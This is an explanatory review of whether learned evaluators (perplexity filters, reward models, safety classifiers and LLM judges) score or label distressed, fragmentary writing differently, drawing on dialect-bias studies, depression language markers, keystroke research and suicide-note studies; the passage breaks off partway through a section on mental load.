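# Do reward models, safety classifiers and quality filters penalize the language of genuine distress?

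## What learned evaluators do and what it would mean for them to penalize distress

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores, ranks, labels or filters text. Companies that build chatbots and other language models (programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it) depend on evaluators at almost every stage. They use them to select the web pages a model learns from, train it to give answers people like, check its conversations for danger, and grade it afterwards. Most evaluators were trained on edited text and the judgments of paid raters. People in distress may write quite differently, in fragments, with errors, repetition and raw emotion. The question is whether evaluators treat such writing, or the people who produce it, worse.

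Someone might send a chatbot this carefully edited message: "I haven't slept properly for a week, and I don't think I can go on like this. My sister doesn't know. How do I tell her?" When more distressed, the same person might type: "cant sleep its been a week. i cant go on like this i cant. my sister doesnt know how do i even tel her". Both versions mention the lost sleep and the sister, and both contain a sentence that may or may not hint at suicide. They differ mostly in surface form (spelling, grammar, punctuation, case and word choice) rather than in meaning.

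### Four evaluators and one message

On a public forum, the message might meet a quality filter, a rule or model that decides which web documents enter a language model's training data. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, describe how developers moved from hand-written rules to trained models, including filters that use perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The calculation takes the probability the model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) in light of the tokens before it, multiplies these probabilities, and raises the product to the power of −1/N, where N is the number of tokens:

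perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 have a product of 1/256 and therefore a perplexity of 4. If the last token is instead a misspelling with a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity rises to 16. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so the same misspelling among 400 tokens would raise a perplexity of 4 only to about 4.06. A single misspelling therefore raises the perplexity of a short message much more than that of a long one.

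Seo and colleagues describe a procedure in which a small reference model computes the perplexity of every document, and the developer discards the documents farthest from the median in either direction. Misspellings raise perplexity, but repetition tends to lower it, because a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict. So we can't tell from the definition alone whether the fragmentary message, "i cant go on like this i cant", would be farther from the median than the edited sentence. If the filter did discard the page, its author would never notice, but future models would learn from less writing of that kind.

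In a chatbot's training the message could serve as a prompt, the text a user sends. The evaluator there is a reward model, a model trained on human or AI preferences that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Its training data consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a mark on the one the rater chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

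P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The difference between two replies' scores determines the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one, so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, as do scores of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies that raters chose tend to have the higher scores. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well.

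In practice, the difference between two scores can be tiny. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show a reward model that gave −3.0312 to a long, well-formatted but false explanation of why leaves change color, and −3.0468 to a short, correct one. By the formula, that is a 50.4% preference for the false explanation, but a developer who simply keeps the higher-scoring reply would choose it every time.

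If the message reaches a live chatbot, it may go through a safety classifier, a model that labels text by risk or harm, such as abuse, self-harm or suicide risk. OpenAI's moderation tool for outside developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, with higher numbers for greater confidence. One category covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and another covers a speaker who expresses an intention to engage in it. The tool scores the user's input and the model's output separately. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, so a high score may lead to a blocked message, a human reviewer or help. In December 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described a classifier that scans active conversations and triggers a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts.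 A low score from that classifier would be bad for the writer of the late-night message, because the banner might not appear.

A general language model can also act as judge. The developer gives it instructions, the user's message and one or more replies, then uses its verdict. The *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook reprints an influential judging prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail among the factors to consider. The list doesn't include whether a reply suits the state of the person who asked, though a developer could add that in a sentence. For the late-night message, a judge using this list might well favor a thorough answer about sleep over a short one that responds to "i cant go on like this".

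### What "penalize" can mean

An evaluator may score a fragmentary message lower than an edited version of the same message. It may also mislabel the message, either by missing the distress or by treating it as abuse. Or the writer may get a worse response, such as a vaguer answer, a refusal, or one that doesn't mention a helpline. Each can happen without the others, and a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

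Correctly labeling distress does not guarantee a good response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that some content got past the company's blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The same post describes a person who, after two nights without sleep, cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might not recognize the danger. That example doesn't depend on bad spelling or sad words, so an evaluator that handles every typing error perfectly could still miss it.

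Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) use two terms for harm in *Rejected Dialects*, a study of reward models and dialect. Representational harm occurs when a system treats a group's language as deficient or leaves it out. Quality-of-service harm occurs when the system works less well for that group. A filter that discards fragmentary writing risks representational harm even if no distressed person receives a bad answer as a result.

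The effect of a reward model on distressed language depends on whether that language is in the prompt or the reply. In training, the reward model scores the assistant's reply, while the distressed person's message is usually in the prompt, which is the same for every candidate reply. Suppose the misspellings in a prompt lowered every candidate's score by half a point. The half point cancels in the preference formula, so neither the ranking nor the predicted preference changes. The prompt's wording causes harm only if it changes the ranking. For example, a reply that helps the writer plan a talk with the sister might score higher than a list of sleep tips after the edited prompt, but lower than the same list after the fragmentary one. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to give the sleep tips to people who write in fragments.

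Misspellings in a prompt could change how a reward model ranks the replies. The model may extract less of the prompt's meaning and then judge replies against a need it has only partly identified. It may also rely on shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues study five stylistic features that can sway reward models, including length, exclamation marks and the share of a reply's tokens that also occur in the prompt. A prompt that contains "tel" and "doesnt" shares fewer tokens with a correctly spelled reply, which could disturb this last shortcut, but that is a conjecture they did not test.

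A reward model may also give lower scores to replies written in the user's own style. For a dialect speaker, this pushes the chatbot toward answering in a variety of English that isn't theirs. It probably harms a distressed person much less, since few people who type "tel her" want typing errors back. A reward model scores the person's own words directly only in less common setups, such as when Mire and colleagues put human-written texts in place of the reply and left the prompt empty.

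### Errors, dialect, emotion and disfluency

The fragmentary message contains three features that are easy to confuse. "Tel" is a typing error, since the writer knows the word and missed a key. The second "i cant" is a disfluency, a break in the flow of language such as a fragment, restart, repetition or filler. "I can't go on like this" is emotional wording, and it remains in the edited version, correctly punctuated. A distress marker is a feature that research has shown to be more frequent or stronger when people are depressed, in crisis or overloaded. We can't tell from one message whether any of these three features is a distress marker.

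Dialect follows grammatical rules, unlike typing errors. Speakers of African American English can say "my sister at work" where Standard American English, the mainstream American variety, requires "my sister is at work". They keep the "is" in "I don't know where she is" because the grammar of African American English requires it there. A model trained mostly on Standard American English may assign low probability to both the missing "is" and a typing error, but the person who wrote "my sister at work" has made no mistake and may be content.

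Much of the evidence on how evaluators respond to surface form comes from studies of dialect. These studies are relevant to distress because they can show that an evaluator's output changes with form even when meaning stays the same, and because one suspected cause could apply to both dialect and distress. Mire and colleagues suggest that their results arise partly because African American English is rare in the data used to train reward models. Fragmentary late-night messages from people in distress may also be rare in that data.

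Results on dialect could overstate or understate the penalty for distressed writing. They could overstate it because racial prejudice may lower the scores that raters and models give African American English, and that prejudice need not affect how they score a white user's typing errors. They could understate it because dialect is systematic, so a model with enough examples can learn its rules, whereas a distressed writer may misspell the same word two ways in one message. The bigger problem with the analogy is that a good evaluator should usually return the same result for the same meaning in two dialects, but often should return a different result when a message shows signs of distress, because those signs are information. A safety classifier that ignored them all would treat every writing style fairly but fail to protect the people it is meant for.

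### The matched-pair test

Researchers usually isolate the effect of surface form by giving the same evaluator a matched pair, two texts with the same meaning but different surface forms. *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces the idea to a 1960 sociolinguistics study by Lambert and colleagues. Participants heard the same passage in two accents, or "guises", and answered questions about the speakers. Since the content was constant, any difference in the answers reflected an attitude to the speaker's group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models.

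Researchers often summarize the results as an effect size, d. For paired scores, d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it depends on how consistent a penalty is as well as how large. Suppose a reward model scores edited texts 0.1 points higher than the originals on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d is 1, which is large by the usual conventions. But under the preference formula, a gap of 0.1 points raises the predicted chance that the edited text is preferred only from 50% to 52.5%.

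Whether a model sees the two texts together or separately also matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more dialect bias when models rate both texts together than when they rate each one alone. A classifier normally receives a crisis message without an edited version beside it, so separate ratings are closer to actual use.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran their test on texts that did not match in meaning, because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different topics. A test that removes those differences may underestimate the harm speakers face in practice. Distressed people may likewise differ from calm people in both topic and spelling.

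The weakest point is the rewritten half of each pair, which may not resemble real writing. Mire and colleagues converted standard text into African American English with fixed rules of grammar and sound. In an earlier validation, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the rules that imitate sound 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Reward models consistently scored the rule-made versions lower than the originals, but results were mixed on pairs written by people. The artificial rewriting may explain this difference, but the human-written pairs also came mainly from social media and had no prompts, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

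Using a language model to do the rewriting creates a different problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) includes model-generated Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin versions of 260 sentences, checked by two native speakers, with the caution that these versions reflect what a model has absorbed about the varieties. If a model were told to rewrite a calm message "as if in crisis," the result would likewise reflect what the model has absorbed about how people in crisis write.

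Editing real distressed messages into standard form keeps the distressed half of each pair authentic, but it can also remove meaning. In the late-night message, correcting "tel" loses nothing. The edited version also drops the second "i cant", though, which a crisis counselor might consider the most important part of the message. If a safety classifier gives the original a higher risk score, we can't tell from the pair alone whether the classifier is overreacting to untidy text or responding to something the edit deleted.

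## How depression changes wording, sentences and typing

An evaluator that scores untidy text differently may be responding to real information about the writer, but only if distress makes writing untidy. Depression is a good test case because researchers have pooled its effects on language across dozens of studies. On average, depressed people choose slightly different words. There is weaker evidence that they write simpler or more repetitive sentences, and hardly any direct evidence that the messages they send contain more spelling errors.

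### The words people choose

Most of this research relies on Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories and calculates each category as a percentage of the text. One category contains first-person singular pronouns, such as "I", "me" and "my". Others contain words for negative and positive emotions. Psychologists expected depressed people to use more "I" words because they tend to dwell on themselves. They also expected more negative and fewer positive emotion words, based on Aaron Beck's 1967 argument that depressed people notice what fits a negative view of themselves, the world and the future, and filter out the rest.

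*Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) pooled 28 papers on these three categories. All the participants had completed an accepted depression questionnaire or interview, which ruled out studies that just assume people who post about depression have it. Some papers compared a depressed group with a healthy one. The effect size for this comparison, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. Other papers measured the correlation, r, between word use and the severity of depression. An r of 0 means no relationship, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

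| Word category | Depressed vs. healthy (d) | Correlation with severity (r) | Participants in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular pronouns | 0.44 (10 studies) | 0.19 (12 studies) | 1,842 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.72 (6 studies) | 0.12 (7 studies) | 1,149 |
| Positive emotion words | −0.38 (7 studies) | −0.21 (10 studies) | 1,387 |

If word use follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.44 means a randomly chosen depressed person has about a 62% chance of using "I" words at a higher rate than a randomly chosen healthy person. For negative emotion words the figure is 69%, but that result is less certain. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that some studies that found no effect were never published. The 95% confidence interval for d is also wide, from 0.32 to 1.13.

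The pronoun finding has held up better. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and deliberately included many unpublished results. They found an r of 0.13, with no sign that it depended on gender or on whether a result had been published. The correlation is real but small, since pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression (r squared).

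Absolutist words, such as "always", "totally" and "entire", express magnitude or probability without nuance. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, measured how often 19 of these words appeared in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. The words made up 0.97% of the text on control forums, such as those for students, parents and cancer patients. The figure was 1.45% on anxiety forums and on depression forums, and 1.80% on forums about suicidal thoughts.

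Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report effect sizes above 3 for the comparisons with the control forums. But members of the same kind of forum differed a lot from one another, with standard deviations of 0.85 to 1.04 percentage points. Dividing the gaps between group averages by that spread gives a d of about 0.5 for depression and 0.9 for suicidal thoughts. These smaller values aren't equivalent to the published ones, which come from a statistical model that transforms the data and gives more weight to people who wrote more, but they are a better guide to how much two individuals are likely to differ.

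It is also unclear whether absolutist words indicate present distress. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found high rates of these words on forums for people who felt they had recovered from depression, and argue that the words reflect a style of thinking more than distress. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* reports that people who used more absolutist words had more severe depression at the end of the study, but the words did not help predict that severity once the analysis accounted for how depressed people had been at the start.

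Pronouns and emotion words may indicate distress of any kind, not depression in particular. *Language of Depression and Anxiety* (2023) notes that many studies use questionnaires that may measure general distress, often in samples with few clinically depressed people. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences* (Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Tackman and colleagues in which the link between depression and "I" words shrank once the analysis controlled for neuroticism, a general tendency toward negative emotion. This is a serious problem for diagnosing depression from text, but it matters less here because an evaluator that penalized the language of general misery would harm anxious and grieving people too.

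### Topic, language and the individual

Depression may affect people's wording only when they write about something bad. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) had 457 American students complete a questionnaire about depressive symptoms and write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, while music matching the topic's mood played. Among students who wrote about a sad experience, the more depressed ones used more negative language (r = 0.17) and more "I" words (r = 0.15). Depression did not correlate significantly with any of the four language measures in the group that wrote about a happy experience. A further analysis suggested that this difference came from the topic rather than the mood the task induced.

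By contrast, *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* reports that students with depressive symptoms used more negative words than their healthy peers when recalling both sad memories (2.0% against 1.5%) and happy ones (1.5% against 0.9%). The American result deserves more weight because this study had only about 60 participants, but the results could also differ because of language or culture.

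Witkowska and colleagues cite research in which larger swings in a person's use of negative emotion words were associated with more severe depression on Facebook but less severe depression on Twitter. Tuck and colleagues mention evidence that the pronoun link holds for White social media users but not for Black users.

In Korean, using "I" more often may not be a marker of depression at all. For *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025) recorded 304 interviews with 92 patients with bipolar disorder over a year. Software transcribed the speech and translated it into English so that LIWC could count the words. Patients with more severe depression used more words about death, the strongest of the 14 language features that tracked severity, and fewer positive emotion words. But the use of "I" did not track severity. Min and colleagues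 point out that Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun when the subject is clear, and that the marker may be weaker in a sample where everyone already has a mood disorder. English usually requires an "I" even where the Korean speaker left it out, so the translation software probably added some of the pronouns LIWC counted.

Even markers that reliably separate groups are poor at identifying individuals. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on the sound and wording of the interviews. It flagged 72.5% of the recordings from patients with moderate to severe depression and correctly cleared 67.4% of the others. Of the recordings it flagged, 62% came from depressed patients, compared with 42% of all recordings. Among 1,000 users, 50 of them depressed, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 36 of the depressed users and about 310 of the others, so only about one flag in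 ten would be correct.

Other classifiers do somewhat better. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled accuracy of 80%. But a classifier can score high in a mostly healthy sample by labeling nearly everyone healthy. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates for depressed and healthy people, so guessing yields 50%. The pooled balanced accuracy is 71%.

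Short messages make the task harder still. Words about death made up about 0.24% of the Korean interviews, or two or three in an average interview of just over 1,000 words. At that rate, most 25-word messages would contain none, even if the writer was severely depressed.

### Simpler sentences, repetition and length

There is much less evidence on sentence structure than on word choice. In *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues (2025) brought together 24 earlier reviews, ten of which covered language. They cite four reviews that found depressed people use more first-person language and five that found they express more negative emotion. They cite only one that found depressed people's language is often unclear, repetitive and incoherent, and only one other that found they use fewer complex sentences and fewer adverbial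 clauses (such as "because I haven't slept"). Močnik and colleagues give no effect size for either of these last two findings and did not assess the quality of the reviews. The two reviews behind them also covered speech, so some of this may describe how depressed people talk and not how they write.

Even if these findings are correct, they aren't evidence of errors. "My sister doesn't know" is a simple sentence that would probably be easy for a language model to predict. Repetition is also ambiguous. Močnik and colleagues cite two reviews that found more ruminative language in depression, meaning that people return to the same painful thoughts. People can do that in well-formed sentences, without disfluencies like "i cant go on like this i cant".

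Findings conflict on whether depressed people write less. Of the reviews that Močnik and colleagues cite, two report that depressed people talk or write less, particularly on social media. Another reports mixed results, and a fourth found that depression went with more characters in text messages. Tuck and colleagues found no correlation between depression and the number of words, though everyone had the same three minutes and the analysis left out texts of 40 words or fewer. *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents*, which studied what teenagers typed, reports no link between depression and daily word count, although the more depressed teenagers used more negative emotion words. Length matters because a misspelling generally affects a perplexity filter's score more in a shorter text, but these studies don't establish that depressed people consistently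 write less.

### What keyboards record

Keystroke studies measure how people type instead of what they write. Participants install a custom phone keyboard that logs their typing for weeks. Depending on the study, it records how long each key is held down, the delay between keys, typing speed, the share of key presses that are backspaces, and how often autocorrect activates. Some of these keyboards don't store the text, to protect privacy.

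Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, recruited 19 people with bipolar disorder for eight weeks. Trained staff interviewed them by phone every week and rated their depression and mania. Only nine participants provided enough data to analyze, with 626,641 keystrokes between them. Higher depression ratings were associated with longer delays between keys and more autocorrections. A one-standard-deviation increase in the autocorrect rate corresponded to about 2.7 more points on a depression scale where the average rating was about 12. Backspaces had no significant relationship with depression (P = 0.99, where a value below 0.05 is usually required for significance).

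Zulueta and colleagues suggest that people make more typing errors when depressed because they concentrate less well. Their study is the most direct support for the idea that depression makes typing less accurate, but it used data from nine people and tested seven measures in one model. The idea is consistent with research described in *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, in which people who did better on a test of mental flexibility typed faster and more consistently through the day, while people with mood disorders tended to do worse on the test.

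A larger study, *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), followed 101 adults with mood disorders and 27 without for up to four weeks. Backspaces made up 16.5% of daily key presses among those with mood disorders and 14.5% among those without, not a significant difference (P = 0.11). Liu and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the participants into low, medium and high users of the key. The medium group was more depressed than the low group. The nine people in the high group were not, but they had more symptoms of mania.

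Backspace use is hard to interpret because people press the key to fix errors and also when they reconsider what they want to say. Liu and colleagues also excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, so we can't learn from their results how people type in a crisis.

*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) found no significant correlation between depression and any feature of wording or typing, including pronouns, negative emotion words and backspaces, after correction for the number of tests. For two weeks, the 60 participants, all native Dutch speakers and mostly of student age, used a custom keyboard that recorded their typing and text, and answered questions about their emotions ten times a day. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no correlation between depression and the number of backspaces.

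Moment-to-moment emotions did correlate with typing, but the significant correlations were only between 0.05 and 0.10. For instance, participants typed slightly more when they felt worse. The null result for depression makes a strong effect of mild symptoms on everyday typing unlikely, but the study could easily have missed an effect of severe depression because few participants were depressed. Their average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 3.

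### Spelling after autocorrect

Autocorrect can fix a typing error before the message is sent. If someone types "tel" and the phone changes it to "tell", a keystroke study logs an autocorrection, but the evaluator receives a correctly spelled word. So the people Zulueta and colleagues studied may have made more typing errors when depressed without sending more misspelled words. We can't check, because the study's keyboard did not store the letters people typed.

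Autocorrect seems to remove most spelling errors from ordinary text messages. *Texting Teens in Transition* (Rempel, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2014) analyzed text conversations between nurses and teenagers with heart disease. The study wasn't about depression, but the researchers classified every error. They found only two true spelling errors, and attributed the low number to spellcheck and autocorrect. Typing errors were somewhat more common. In some, autocorrect had left or inserted the wrong word, as in "Can u plead get me the information". An error like that could be worse for an evaluator than an obvious misspelling, because each word looks valid and only the sentence as a whole is odd.

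Missing punctuation and capitals were far more common. The teenagers left out 146 periods and 68 capital letters. The nurses, who were at work and presumably calm, made fewer errors overall but still left out 34 periods. People text that way, so missing apostrophes and a lowercase "i" in a late-night message are weak evidence that its author is distressed.

On this evidence, misspelled and fragmentary text is not an established marker of depression. The well-supported markers are word choices, which can appear in correctly spelled text. But researchers have mostly studied text after fragments were removed. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone collected only posts of at least 100 words in continuous prose. Tuck and colleagues told their students that they didn't need to write in complete sentences, but then dropped the shortest texts and counted only words. Min and colleagues removed utterances shorter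 than three seconds. These studies could therefore have missed any link between depression and fragmentary writing.

Word counts can also miss misspelled words. In the study by Carlier and colleagues, LIWC recognized 87% of the words people spoke but only 54% of the words they typed, partly because of typos and other irregular spellings. If depressed people do misspell more words, LIWC would undercount other markers of depression, such as negative emotion words, in the messages with the most errors.

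Editing the fragmentary late-night message about the sister leaves its share of first-person singular pronouns, the best-supported marker of depression, almost unchanged. They make up 4 of the 24 words in the original and 5 of the 26 in the edited version. Neither version contains a word for an emotion or an absolutist word like "always". If an evaluator gives this matched pair very different scores, pronouns are unlikely to be the reason. An evaluator could still give lower scores to self-focused or negative language wherever it occurs, but testing that would require comparing messages that differ in what they say.

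## How acute crisis and mental load change language

Most research on the language of depression describes how people write over the months it can last. A message written in an acute crisis may look different. There is decent evidence that a crisis changes what people want to say. It may also leave them less attention for spelling and grammar, but the evidence that they make more errors comes mainly from laboratory experiments, most of them on speech, and studies of suicide notes do not support that claim.

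### Genuine and imitated suicide notes

The psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow published the standard collection of suicide notes in 1957. *The Language of Suicide Notes* (Shapero, 2011) describes how they took 33 notes from the 721 that Shneidman had gathered at the Los Angeles County coroner's office, then asked men who were not suicidal to write the note they would leave if they were about to kill themselves. They found these men through labor unions, fraternal groups and the wider community, and excluded anyone who showed signs of personality disturbance or morbid thoughts. All 66 writers were white, Protestant, American-born men aged 25 to 59. Each non-suicidal man was paired with a suicidal man of the same occupational level and within five years of his age.

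The two notes in a pair come from the same type of author but differ in meaning, so comparing them can't isolate surface form. The comparison shows what a calm man gets wrong when he imagines being suicidal. Whatever he gets right doesn't show up as a difference, even though it can be central to genuine notes. Ioannou and Debowska (2014), in *Genuine and Simulated Suicide Notes*, found that love, a positive view of the partner and apology form the core of both genuine and simulated notes.

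Osgood and Walker (1959), in *Motivation and Language Behavior*, assumed that someone about to die writes in a state of heightened motivation, which strengthens the language habits that are already strongest. They therefore predicted that suicide notes would be more stereotyped, demanding, conflicted and disorganized than other writing. They measured disorganization by the average length of simple sentences, after splitting compound sentences into their parts, and by the number of "structural disturbances", which included awkward constructions, missing material, and errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation.

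They first compared 69 suicide notes with 72 ordinary letters. According to Shapero, three of the predictions held: the notes had more repeated phrases, more pleas and demands, and more all-or-nothing words such as "always" and "never", similar to the absolutist words Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone later counted on internet forums. But the notes were not more disorganized, and men's notes had longer sentence segments than the letters.

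Osgood and Walker's comparison of suicide notes with letters is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people on the verge of suicide make more errors, and it found no sign that they do. It has two weaknesses. Men wrote 40 of the notes but only 13 of the letters. Osgood and Walker also needed texts of about 100 words or more, so they dropped the shortest notes, which may have been the most fragmentary.

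Fewer measures separated genuine notes from imitations. The genuine notes contained more pleas and demands, fewer qualifying words and more ambivalence toward the writer and other people. Shapero reports that Osgood and Walker also counted structural disturbances in this comparison, but they did not stress errors among the differences.

Later researchers reanalyzed the same 66 notes with better statistics. In the table below, the reading grade comes from *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues, 2010), and the other figures come from *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules* (Jones and Bennell, 2007).

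| Average per note | Genuine | Imitated |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 105 | 65 |
| Words per sentence | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| School grade needed to read it | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Expressions of positive feeling | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Instructions to survivors | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Genuine notes are longer, which tends to raise their raw counts. Per 100 words, they contain about 3.7 expressions of positive feeling, against 2.9 in the imitations. The difference in sentence length has an effect size (d) of 0.5, so a randomly chosen genuine note has shorter sentences than a randomly chosen imitation about 64% of the time. The difference in reading grade mostly reflects sentence length too, since its formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word.

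Pestian and colleagues also had software count the misspellings in each note. The count does not appear among the features that differed most between the groups, or in the formula of their best classifier. The formula did include the number of commas, and more commas made a note look more like an imitation. But they fitted the formula to all 66 notes, so this pattern may be a quirk of the small sample. They also worked from notes printed in a book, and some of the original errors may have disappeared before the software counted them.

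Shapero's thesis adds 286 notes from the coroner's office in Birmingham, England. Shapero examined "cant" and "dont" in these notes as well as "can't" and "don't", so some of the writers left out apostrophes, as many people do when nothing is wrong. In the Los Angeles collection, Shapero looked for odd phrasing and for content that didn't fit the situation. Both were far more common in the imitations, which calm people wrote, than in the genuine notes.

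### Clinicians against software

Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2008), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, asked five mental health professionals to say which of 66 suicide notes were genuine. The professionals were right 71% of the time and the best algorithm 78%, but the difference was not significant. The professionals relied mainly on emotional content, whereas adding information about emotions made the software less accurate.

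The 2010 study repeated the test with 11 professionals and 31 psychiatrists in training. The professionals scored 63% and the trainees 49%, no better than chance, while the best algorithm scored 78%. (These figures are from the paper's abstract; its results table lists 61%, 51% and 74%.) Pestian and colleagues suggest that people focused on the content of the notes, while the software used their structure.

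Jones and Bennell's results complicate that explanation. They tested each note with a rule derived from the other notes. A rule based on four structural features, including sentence length, was right 50% of the time. A rule based on five content features was right 59% of the time, and one that combined sentence length with positive feeling was right 68% of the time. So structure helped only when combined with content. With 66 notes, these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

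Trained people were often wrong here about what a suicidal text looks like. Safety classifiers learn from human judgments of which texts are serious, so their training labels may contain similar errors. The results don't show that clinicians are bad at recognizing danger, because nobody at a crisis service has to tell real notes from imitations.

### Messages from people in crisis

The Los Angeles notes date from the 1940s and 1950s, and messages to crisis services are much closer to what a chatbot receives. *Suitability of Text-Based Communications for the Delivery of Psychological Therapeutic Services*, a review (Dwyer, de Almeida Neto and colleagues, 2021), reports that young people with more severe problems tended to choose text over the telephone when they contacted an Australian helpline.

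The largest study of such messages, *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 661,131 messages from 6,962 users of krisenchat, a German crisis service for children and young adults. The messages contained 8.87 million words, or about 13 words each. The late-night message about the sister, at 24 words, is nearly twice that length. An evaluator that scored each krisenchat message separately would have very little text to judge. People also tend to split a sentence across several chat messages, so a fragment isn't necessarily a symptom.

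First-person singular pronouns made up 11.6% of a user's words on average. Users whose counselors recorded psychiatric symptoms used more of these pronouns, more negative emotion words and more negations such as "not" and "never". The effects were small. Each additional percentage point of negative emotion words raised the odds of recorded symptoms by 15%. For a user with a 70% chance of symptoms, using one standard deviation more of these words would raise the chance to about 74%. Using more words such as "because" was associated with fewer symptoms, the opposite of what Efe and colleagues had predicted.

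The counselors identified the symptoms from the same conversations, so the link between words and symptoms is partly circular. A user who writes about feeling hopeless will use negative words and also lead the counselor to record depression. Efe and colleagues measured only word categories, not spelling or grammar.

A better way to study a crisis is to compare the same people at different times. For *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?*, Glenn, Nobles, Barnes and Teachman collected 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide. The participants identified from memory when they had made attempts and when they had been at lower risk, such as when they had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research Finds Text Messages Can Help Predict Suicide Attempts* reports the main result, that anger rose and positive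 emotion fell more in the days before an attempt than at other times.

*In their own words* reports what five adolescents typed on their phones before a suicide-related hospitalization. For four of them, negative language and suicide-related language both rose above their own averages during the last ten days. The fifth showed neither increase. One adolescent's suicide-related language reached 11 times its usual level on the day before hospitalization. The sharpest increases came within the last five days, which would give a classifier little time to detect the change.

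Broad word categories can miss changes that narrower ones detect. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* found no change in overall positive or negative emotion words in the weeks around suicidal episodes. But anxiety words rose sharply between the third and second week before an episode, sadness words rose in the last week, and swear word use also changed. *Smartphone based text obtained via passive sensing* analyzed text from phone screenshots and found that words related to suicide and general risk tracked people's reports of their own suicidal thoughts. Screenshots also capture what a person reads, so that result isn't purely about writing.

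"I" words are the best-supported marker of depression, but they seem to be a much weaker sign of immediate danger. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, a review of smartphone studies, reports that self-focus did not reliably separate higher-risk from lower-risk periods in some analyses. One possible reason is that people who already think about suicide use many "I" words all the time.

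Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019), in *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, found much the same when they compared different people. They interviewed 52 young Germans over Instagram chat, all of whom had posted pictures of self-injury and thought about suicide at some time. Those who were suicidal on the day of the interview used more negative emotion words than the rest (1.95% of words against 1.57%, d = 0.66). Pronoun use did not differ significantly, and neither did the Flesch reading-ease score, another formula based on sentence length and syllables. The two groups' picture captions from the previous four weeks did not differ in any of the measured categories.

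Brown and colleagues cite an earlier study of mental health forums in which less readable writing was a sign that someone would start to discuss suicide. Another study found no difference, and the Los Angeles notes were easier to read than their imitations. Readability formulas also don't count errors, so "How do i even tel her" gets almost the same score as its corrected version.

### Speaking and writing under mental load

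Psychologists have good reason to expect a crisis to disrupt language, because planning a sentence, finding the words and checking for mistakes all take attention, and so does worry. Researchers can imitate the effect of worry by giving people a second task while they speak. In Oomen and Postma's *Effects of Divided Attention on the Production of Filled Pauses and Repetitions* (2001), people told stories while identifying shapes by touch. They used more fillers such as "uh" and repeated themselves more than when they only told stories.

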